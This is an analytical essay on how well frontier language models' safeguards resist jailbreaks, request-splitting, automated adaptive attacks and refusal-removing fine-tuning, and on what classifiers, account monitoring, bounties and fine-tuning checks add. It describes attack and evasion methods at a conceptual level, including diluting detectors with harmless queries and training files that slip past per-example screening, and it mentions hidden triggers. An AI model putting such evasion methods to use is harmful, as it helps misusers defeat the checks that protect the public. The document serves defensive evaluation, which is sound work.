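A model's good score on direct requests is little evidence that it will resist public tricks. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only one of 360 requests, even with ten tries at each. But almost half of the expert's attacks each got it to answer at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has proposed a standard way to measure this drop. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and a metric called the Resilience Gap, which is the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under jailbreak:

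$$\text{Resilience Gap} = S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

The gap between a model's safety scores with and without a jailbreak can mislead when reported alone. Suppose one model replies safely to 95% of dangerous requests, and to 75% of them under a jailbreak, while another drops from 60% to 55%. The first model's gap is 20 points and the second's is five, but the first is safer both with and without the jailbreak, so developers should publish both scores.

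The newest edition, from February 2026, has no scores. MLCommons describes it as groundwork for a benchmark, because testers have been using informal collections of attacks that differ between organisations. Its method assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack affects a model, so that different testers will label it the same way. Testers then run the same system with and without the attack. MLCommons also found that a grader can be accurate overall but perform poorly on particular kinds of attack, so it recommends checking the grader on each kind separately. FAR.AI's results in biology support this recommendation.

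The MLCommons method, like the benchmarks that Cisco criticised, covers only single messages. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Later models

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models, and others have since overtaken the four in its first edition. Tests with different methods suggest that a developer's position can change quickly. The security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last when it added them to its index in August (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 93.05.

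F5 scores models differently from FAR.AI, so this doesn't establish that Grok 4.7 would pass the Minimal Standard, but it is a good reason not to assume that the \$58 figure still applies. Newer models also don't always improve. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, expert-chosen universal jailbreaks disappeared in biology, but their number stayed the same or rose in each of the other four domains.

### What real cases can and can't tell us

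People have got harmful help from these models outside the laboratory. Timm and colleagues cite news reports about lone actors who used AI to plan shootings and bombings, including the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. One of the news reports covers an allegation, made in a Florida lawsuit, that OpenAI let ChatGPT help mass shooters. They also cite research on the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram, which has used leading models in combat and in its daily operations.

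Developers' reports tend to cover attackers more capable than low-effort misusers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described disrupting a cyber espionage campaign in which AI did much of the work. Timm and colleagues count the campaign among attacks by nation states, so it belongs with skilled jailbreakers and is weak evidence about someone who tries two tricks from a forum.

Either kind of report is a poor guide to how often refusals work, because people who give up after a refusal don't appear in it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to help with a crime, 900 give up when it refuses, and 100 get some help. If police later trace five crimes to these conversations, all five cases will involve a model that helped, and the refusals will seem to have failed every time, even though they stopped 90% of the people who asked.

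A developer's report has the opposite bias. It lists only accounts that the developer's monitoring caught, so monitoring seems to work in every case. It omits people who went unnoticed, including those who got what they wanted in a single polite conversation. Neither list gives a break rate, because neither includes everyone who tried.

A developer could estimate part of what its monitoring misses by comparing the accounts it flagged with the crimes police traced to its chatbot. If police traced 20 crimes and the monitoring had already flagged five of those accounts, it catches roughly a quarter of the people who go on to commit crimes that police can trace. An estimate from 20 cases would be rough and would leave out crimes that police never connected to a chatbot, but it would still be more informative than a count of banned accounts.

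The developer can also use its logs to measure directly how many people reword their request after a refusal, how many try a known jailbreak and how many stop. These counts would replace the invented 8,000, 1,500 and 500 in the example at the start of this section. But some of the people who stop will have opened a different chatbot instead of giving up on the crime.

### Trying another model

FAR.AI doubts that refused attackers will give up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them continuing until they settle for something less severe, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that complies. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the least protected capable model that attackers can reach.

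At July prices, the cheapest universal jailbreak would cost about \$58 if the four tested models were the only ones available and gave equally good answers. Better safeguards on Fable 5 wouldn't raise that price. If the developer of Grok 4.5 matched the strongest safeguards, the price would rise to \$278. It would pass \$14,200 only if Google matched them too. Open models, which people can run with their refusals removed, push the price down further.

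The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating for jailbreaks follows the same reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models or tools can already do. Help with knocking a website offline would get zero, for example, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum adds that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful. The baseline rises as models improve, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

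A developer's refusals can still be useful when a weaker model is available. The most capable model may refuse to give help that no other model can provide. Switching models also takes effort, and low-effort misusers are the people least willing to make it. If half of them gave up after each refusal, one refusal would stop half even if every other model answered everything, and three in a row would stop 87.5%. Nobody has published the real share who give up, which is probably the most important unknown for this tier.

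A developer's refusals protect its own product better than they protect the public, because people who are refused can try other models. If the developer's model refuses 99.9% of prohibited requests, the number of people who get help somewhere will fall by much less than 99.9%. How much less depends on the help other models would give them.

### A claim a developer can defend

A developer can make a strong public promise about low-effort misusers, as long as it covers only the developer's own product. It could read: "As of 1 December, our chatbot answers fewer than 1% of plainly worded prohibited requests in each of 12 named subjects, even when someone asks ten times. No jailbreak that we know has been public for more than a week works on more than 5% of these requests."

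Direct requests are easier to test than public tricks. If the chatbot answers none of 300 requests in a subject after ten tries each, the developer can claim that fewer than 1% of such requests would get an answer within ten tries. Testing twelve subjects would take 36,000 attempts, which is easy to automate. The requests should be in ordinary language, since FAR.AI's technical questions are ones a better-informed person would ask.

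The subjects a test covers matter because developers defend some far better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute reports that it took five hours to jailbreak models on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful content. Those times are for experts, but they suggest that good results on weapons don't carry over to fraud, stalking or stolen passwords. A man who wants to read his ex-partner's email is asking about one of these less protected subjects. Timm and colleagues tested only weapons and cyberattacks, and they reason that a model with weak safeguards there probably has weak ones elsewhere too, but strong safeguards there don't imply strong ones elsewhere.

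The developer should collect new public jailbreaks from forums and repositories after it last trained the model and its classifiers. It should try exact copies, which most people in this tier will use, and lightly reworded versions. It should record when each jailbreak appeared and when it stopped working. People should read a sample of the replies in every subject, because a grader that misses a third of the successes could make a 7% break rate look lower than 5%.

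The claim should also cover accounts. The developer can publish how many people reword a request after a refusal, how many of them then succeed, and how long it takes to act on the accounts that succeed. An outside tester could check the response time by opening accounts without warning the monitoring team, using public jailbreaks from them, and timing how long the developer takes to act.

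## Skilled jailbreakers

A skilled jailbreaker can find a new way past a refusal after the public tricks stop working. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so protection against skilled jailbreakers depends on how long they need to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them on certain kinds of request.

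### The record in expert hours

The best result for defenders is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in January 2026. Participants in a bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind Anthropic's newest classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours, one person found an attack that worked on more than five of the eight.

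Three months later AISI did much better against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model's system card reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to build a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

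In June, according to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5 reported that AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't specify how many kinds of request the jailbreak covered.

### Why six hours and 1,736 hours can both be true

The 1,736 hours are the total for all participants, while one expert effort succeeded in six hours. If participants found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of less than about 580 hours per jailbreak, but only for the people who joined the bounty.

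Better attackers can succeed where others failed on the same system. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the version of Anthropic's classifiers just before the January one, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success is the best reason not to read the January result as a limit on what AISI could do.

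The tests also covered different subjects, with Anthropic asking about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and AISI's work on GPT-5.5 concerning cyberattacks. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, so a developer can block requests about them broadly. Security professionals send requests that look much like a criminal's, so a developer has to block those more narrowly, which probably leaves more gaps. Anthropic's graders also required a certain level of detail for a jailbreak to count as successful, while OpenAI's card mentions only prohibited content.

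Attack methods also improved between the two tests. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that needs only ordinary customer access. CNAS says the method made jailbreaks easier to find again, but doesn't establish that AISI used it on GPT-5.5. If CNAS is right, Anthropic's figure was out of date within weeks.

Expert teams' results seem a better guide to skilled jailbreakers than results from fixed toolkits, because one capable person is enough to produce a working jailbreak and toolkits can miss what such people find. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in July, 500 of them chosen by an expert, produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a month after AISI succeeded.

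### What refusal training achieves by itself

Refusal training alone doesn't stop skilled jailbreakers for long. When outside experts tested GPT-5.5 on biological misuse, sustained jailbreaking got prohibited answers from the model itself. A separate classifier identified the serious cases, and OpenAI reports that its full set of safeguards blocked every serious case the company had verified.

Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model without its production safeguards, which isolates the effect of training. Other models wrote the attacks, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. That measure suits skilled jailbreakers, who need only one attempt to work.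 Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent prompts of similar quality would have about a 59% chance that at least one works. OpenAI relies on its other layers of defense to stop much of what Astra doesn't refuse.

### What classifiers add

When a classifier screens prompts, an attacker needs one prompt that gets past both the classifier and the model's refusals. A prompt that gets past the refusals may be unusual enough for the classifier to flag, and rewording it to seem harmless may stop it from working on the model.

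Anthropic's older system had one classifier for prompts and another that checked replies without the prompt. A prompt and reply that were dangerous together could therefore each look harmless alone. Its replacement, the exchange classifier, checks the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. This made successful attacks harder to find but increased computation by about 50%, because a fairly large model had to process everything.

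Anthropic then put a cheap check first. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activations, scores every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The combination uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair of classifiers and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

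Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four versions. They count an attack as a serious break if it works on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
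| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the serious breaks |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the serious break |

The last system looks best, but a single break is weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's rules over time.

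Attacks that evade the classifiers can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that could evade the older classifiers. The questions have four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What monitoring adds

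A skilled jailbreaker usually fails many times before succeeding. Classifiers evaluate one exchange at a time, but monitoring tracks an account across exchanges, so it can detect the jailbreaker from the repeated attempts.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether content concerns cybersecurity. A reasoning model then assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks high-risk answers. Accounts that pass certain thresholds get an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then restrict the account, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the user. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its safeguards use context from separate conversations.

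When testers keep their accounts through thousands of failed attempts, the expert-hours measured in the test probably understate the time a criminal without a supply of fresh accounts would need.

### Misuse split into harmless-looking requests

Monitoring matters most when no single request deserves a refusal. The soldier who blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all questions a hobbyist could ask. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that safety tests built around openly harmful requests miss a common form of misuse.

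They measured the problem with 50 biology questions, chosen from 4,800 that a strong model had generated. They kept questions that safety-trained models refused, that weak open models usually failed, and on which capable models agreed about the answer. In the attack, a weak open model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong model, and assembled an answer from the replies. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

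| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped the attacker most against GPT-5, the model that best resisted both direct requests and jailbreaks. It answered 48.3% of the parts but almost none of the original questions. Better refusal training may not help much, because a model that refused the parts would also refuse biology students.

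These models are now old, and the questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses count as successes. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out an attack. Still, the result shows that a model with a low break rate under jailbreak can give a patient attacker substantial help.

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attackers. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

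Tracking users worked better. The defence stored each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, rather than the most recent, so that an attacker couldn't remove them from the record just by sending newer ones. A model then judged the stored prompts together. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model as judge and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. But attackers could still weaken every detector by mixing in many harmless queries, and the approach depends on the developer being able to link the queries to one person.

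An AUC of 0.86 is weaker in practice than it sounds. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1% of harmless users would catch only about 21% of the harmful ones. Among a million users, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 21 harmful users and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer couldn't ban everyone it flagged, but could use the flags to decide whose conversations to examine more closely. A second check with independent errors would shorten the list considerably.

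### What bounties and fast repair add

A bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them, and fixing a reported jailbreak stops it from working for anyone else who has it. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI commits to reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing it and testing again. With Astra, OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still failed.

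How quickly jailbreaks are fixed can matter as much as how hard they are to find. If a jailbreak takes six hours to find and lasts 30 days, an attacker who needs access for 60 days must find two, which takes 12 hours. If it takes 30 hours to find and lasts three days, the attacker must find 20, which takes 600 hours. The total work is 50 times greater, though each jailbreak takes only five times as long to find. This probably overstates the attacker's work, because it assumes that every fix makes them start over, when a small change to the old jailbreak is often enough.

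A fix also needs testing by someone trying to break it. OpenAI's outside red-teamers confirmed that later versions of the GPT-5.5 safeguards stopped the attacks they had found earlier. AISI, which had found the universal jailbreak, never got a working copy of the final version. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI fixed many known jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how long AISI would have needed to find another.

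### What verified access adds

Some capabilities help defenders enough that a developer doesn't want to refuse them to everyone. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives such capabilities to companies and security workers who prove their identity. For everyone else, GPT-5.5's monitor blocks large-scale automated searches for software flaws and the development of attacks that chain several flaws. OpenAI plans similar limits on the most sensitive biological capabilities, according to its GPT-5.6 system card.

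Verified access lets a developer set stricter refusals for the public without losing its professional customers. It also lets the developer identify the customer to pursue if something goes wrong. But the public product still has the capability. If only refusals and a monitor separate the public version from the verified one, a jailbreak that gets past both gives an anonymous user the same capabilities as a verified customer. Someone who takes over a verified account gets those capabilities without a jailbreak.

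AISI's latest tests give an idea of what models can do without their safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with professional-grade defences and no planted route in. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168.

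The network had no human defenders, some of its protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, a jailbreak for Astra now appears far more useful to an attacker than one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker repeating such a run on the public product would need a jailbreak that keeps working through 15 hours of tool use, not just one that gets a single answer. This is why it helps that AISI gives separate times for Fable 5, hours for one exchange and days for agent tasks. The long run also creates many more chances for monitoring to detect the attack.

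### Automation

Computing power can replace some of a jailbreaker's skill. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an open model with its refusals removed attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a human expert, and a later round added Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests, from insults to malware. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

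| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One automated rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises of the kind shared on forums almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Adaptive attacks did much better, and most of their successes came in the first step or two. The attacker needed ordinary access, a computer able to run an open model, and a free toolkit, so people who couldn't invent a jailbreak themselves could carry out this kind of attack.

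Each success answered one request, though. Franco wasn't looking for a universal jailbreak, and a 5% success rate over thousands of mixed requests is weak evidence of how long it would take to get 40 consecutive answers about one weapon. The tests also left out production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which would lower the rates. But the tests may have missed some successes, because the judges only saw replies that a first automated scorer had flagged.

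Fable 5's advantage came mostly from not replying. In the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, it returned no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, adaptive attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Not replying does protect the public, but it may also mean more refusals for people with harmless questions.

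The averages combine very different results across subjects. On cyber requests, attacks succeeded in 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.28% against Fable 5, but on misinformation, Fable 5 did the worst of the three models.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to break overall, at 8.19% across the two kinds of attack, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. However, Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and considers the increase better supported than its size.

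Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, and on a larger scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 processor to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few criminals could match that, but an automated search finds only the kinds of attack it can generate.

### Are attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

Few publicly known disasters involve a jailbroken model, but that could be true even if the safeguards didn't work. Few people who could jailbreak a model want to cause a disaster, models have only recently become capable enough to help much, and successful misuse may go unnoticed.

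*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* adds that skilled attackers may be waiting. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, and the same jailbreak may be worth more on a later model. The essay turns this into a small model. Let $h$ be the half-life of an unused jailbreak in months, and let $\tau$ be the time in which model capabilities double. If the value of misuse grows by one unit with every doubling, an attacker who waits $\Delta$ months can expect

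$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right)$$

The essay sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. At that value, the attacker gains by waiting only if the jailbreak has a half-life of more than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the attacker should wait a little over four months, and with a half-life of a year, about 13 months.

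The attacker's gain from waiting is less impressive. At a six-month half-life, waiting gains about 22% over using the jailbreak immediately, which an impatient criminal, or one worried about arrest, would probably ignore. At a year, the gain is about 90%. So the argument depends heavily on $h$, and there is no good public estimate of $h$ for jailbreaks. The essay mentions a median of about five years for secret software flaws, but developers retrain and replace language models much faster than most software.

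Attackers also have little reason to hoard jailbreaks that are quick to make. If AISI can build a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours, an equally skilled criminal can make one when it's needed. Hoarding is more plausible for the best-defended subjects, such as biological weapons, where a working jailbreak might take hundreds of hours.

The assumption of steady growth may also be too cautious. On AISI's simulated network, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who wanted that ability would have gained nothing by using a jailbreak on the earlier model and a lot by saving it for the later one. The essay also points out that capable groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks yet, because earlier models were too weak to be worth the trouble. That seems more likely to me than a secret stockpile, and it would make past experience just as poor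 a guide.

The lack of disasters is weak evidence that safeguards are strong. Suppose a year without a disaster had a 95% probability if safeguards were strong and an 80% probability if they were weak. Someone who started out 50% confident that safeguards were strong should be about 54% confident after such a year.

### Stating the delay and the cost

A developer can honestly claim that, as of a particular date, skilled jailbreakers needed a certain amount of time and money to get past its refusals. For example, it could report: "As of 1 December 2026, four outside specialists with \$20,000 of computing had spent 300 hours each on our public product. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer more than half of our biological questions in usable detail. For cyberattacks, the fastest specialist took 11 hours to get single answers and six days to get the model to carry out agent tasks.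 We fixed that jailbreak in two days, and the same team needed 40 hours to find another."

The time testers took to find the second jailbreak may be the most informative number in that claim, because it measures the product after the first one was fixed. Developers seldom publish it. The claim should specify whether the testers could lose their accounts and whether they tried splitting requests, since a test of jailbreaks alone would miss what Brown and colleagues found.

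At the \$520 an hour that Anthropic's bounty implies, AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost about \$3,100. A criminal group with a budget of \$50,000 could afford that many times over, so the delay would hardly deter it. The 30 hours behind January's partial break would cost \$15,600 and did not produce a universal jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues wrote a safety case with help from the AI Security Institute. In it, developers test each safeguard separately, combine the results to estimate how much the whole system slows an attacker down, and use that delay to estimate how many people would still succeed. After release, they keep updating the estimate with ongoing evidence, such as results from a jailbreak bounty, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the risk rises too far.

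A developer can also use such a bounty to learn when its claim no longer holds. If it claims that finding a universal jailbreak takes 300 hours and a stranger reports one after 20, it should withdraw the figure that day, even if it can fix the jailbreak by the evening.

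## Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model

A fine-tuning service trains a copy of a model on examples that a customer supplies. The customer picks a model and uploads a file of requests paired with the replies they want. The provider runs the training on its own machines and gives the customer the name of the finished copy, which works like any other hosted model. The provider keeps the weights, so the customer can change the copy's behaviour but can't inspect them or run the copy elsewhere.

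Training doesn't need much data. The minimum in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, is ten examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good ones. The provider doesn't have to retrain the whole model either. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which usually freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If $W$ is one of the model's grids of weights, the copy uses

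$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin grids 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Such a small change can still undo refusals, because refusal training itself acts mostly on the first few words of a reply.

### What providers sell in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. In November its timetable listed 6 January 2027 as the cutoff for new training jobs. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from the trade site Digital Matters, gives 15 December and quotes an OpenAI notice that moved the cutoff earlier.

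Existing fine-tuned copies keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which will happen on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* timetable set 23 October 2026 as the removal date for tuned copies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Few self-serve copies will probably remain at OpenAI after January.

Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry. It announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and gave new customers until 31 March to start. It guaranteed training on GPT-4o only until the end of September 2026, so a customer should check whether Microsoft still accepts new jobs. Tessl, a software company, reports that Google and Amazon also offer managed tuning to business customers.

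| Service | Models | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only; copies stop on 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry, closed models (May 2026 list) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Azure subscription; copies of GPT-4o stop on 31 March 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry, open models (May 2026 list) | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b | Public preview |
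| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Business customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Business customers |

The closed models that OpenAI and Microsoft let customers fine-tune date from 2025 or earlier. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a criminal can probably download something better than GPT-4.1. Selling tuning only for old models therefore limits the damage a bad customer can do, even if the provider's checks fail. This may also be true at Google and Amazon, depending on which versions they offer for tuning.

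Fine-tuning an open model through a service is different because the customer could download the same model and train it themselves. The provider's checks can catch an honest customer's mistakes, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can avoid the checks by training the model elsewhere. If the service also hands over the tuned weights, the customer becomes a weight holder.

### Weakening refusals by accident

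The insurance engineer who trains a copy of the model on old claims letters wants it to write like the claims department. The letters all answer requests and include no refusals, so training on them can make the copy more inclined to answer any request, including ones unrelated to insurance.

In tests from May 2026, Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. They call this safety alignment drift, meaning a change in safety behaviour across ordinary requests that needs no hidden trigger. Drift can also make a fine-tuned copy refuse too much.

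They also found that an attack's effect depends heavily on the model and doesn't rise or fall steadily with the model's size. So the engineer can't test only the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini and assume that GPT-4.1 will behave the same way. Some deliberate attacks that worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones, so old results can overstate or understate the current risk.

The harm from accidental weakening depends on who uses the copy. If only claims staff use it, weaker refusals may never matter, but on a public website they could. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask the public copy for help with a crime, and the original model would have answered 0.1% of them. If tuning raised that to 5%, the number who got help would rise from 1 to 50 a year.

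### Removing refusals on purpose

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a customer who wants to remove refusals can do it cheaply. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes experiments from 2023 in a policy brief. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in two models. Training through OpenAI's service cost \$0.20, and the tuned model then helped with a wide range of harmful requests on subjects the examples hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that tuning had removed the safeguards over harmful behaviour the model was already capable of, rather than teaching it new harmful behaviour.

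That was an early service, and providers have since added checks. The price is still relevant because training was never expensive enough to deter malicious customers. Providers have to deter them in other ways, by rejecting their training files, blocking their fine-tuned models and closing their accounts.

### Screening the uploaded examples

Microsoft checks the customer's training file before fine-tuning starts. When it introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it screened for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and said it wanted to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models. If the file contains harmful content above a set severity, Microsoft fails the job, tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

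This screening stops the crudest attempts, such as a file full of violent threats, and warns honest customers whose data include abuse they had overlooked. But those four categories don't name weapons or cyberattacks, so an auditor should ask how the provider screens for them. Some examples in the 2023 experiments weren't openly harmful, and content moderation didn't flag them. Screening wouldn't have helped the insurance engineer, because there is nothing wrong with the letters.

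Even a perfect judge of single examples would miss some harmful files, because training adds up the effects of all of them. Let $R$ be the model's refusal rate on harmful requests. For small updates, the change in $R$ is approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla R \cdot g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on example $i$ (training moves the weights in the opposite direction), and $\nabla R$ is the direction in which refusals increase fastest. Each term is one example's contribution. Suppose a screen could measure these contributions exactly and rejected any example that lowered the refusal rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. A file of 1,000 examples that each lowered it by 0.04 points would pass, and the copy would refuse 40 points less often.

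A stricter screen would soon reject ordinary data, because almost any useful example changes the model a little. Real screens also check an example's text rather than its effect on the weights, and a harmless sentence can have an unwanted effect. The approximation fails over a long training run, where the effect of each example depends on those before it, so judging examples separately is even less reliable.

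### Constraining the training

A provider can also limit how far training moves the model. Microsoft lets customers choose the step size, the number of examples per update and the number of passes through the data, and a provider could cap all three. A provider could also mix refusal examples into every customer's file, or penalise changes to the opening words of the model's replies to harmful requests.

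These limits should help most against accidents, since they work whether or not the training file looks suspicious. A cap on the amount of training is weak against a determined customer. In Qi and colleagues' test, six small updates undid most of Llama-2's refusals, and a service that allowed fewer would be of little use.

When Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of tuning, a defence built for one stage seldom stopped an attack from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's design and earlier safety training. A provider that publishes a good result for one model should therefore repeat the measurement before relying on the same defence for the next.

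### Testing the copy before anyone uses it

Testing the finished copy measures the combined effect of all the training examples, which screening misses. OpenAI assesses each tuned copy in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the copy if too many answers fail. Microsoft also tests tuned copies for harmful replies before customers can use them.

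OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the share of weakened copies that pass. To see why these numbers matter, suppose a provider sends a copy 100 harmful requests in one category and blocks it if it answers more than five. A copy that would answer 3% of such requests has about a 92% chance of passing. If the original model answered 0.1%, the copy answers 30 times as many and will still usually pass, because the provider doesn't compare it with the original.

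Tests like this also miss hidden triggers, which Li and colleagues distinguish from drift. A copy with a hidden trigger acts normally until a particular kind of input makes it do something else. A provider that doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it among its test requests.

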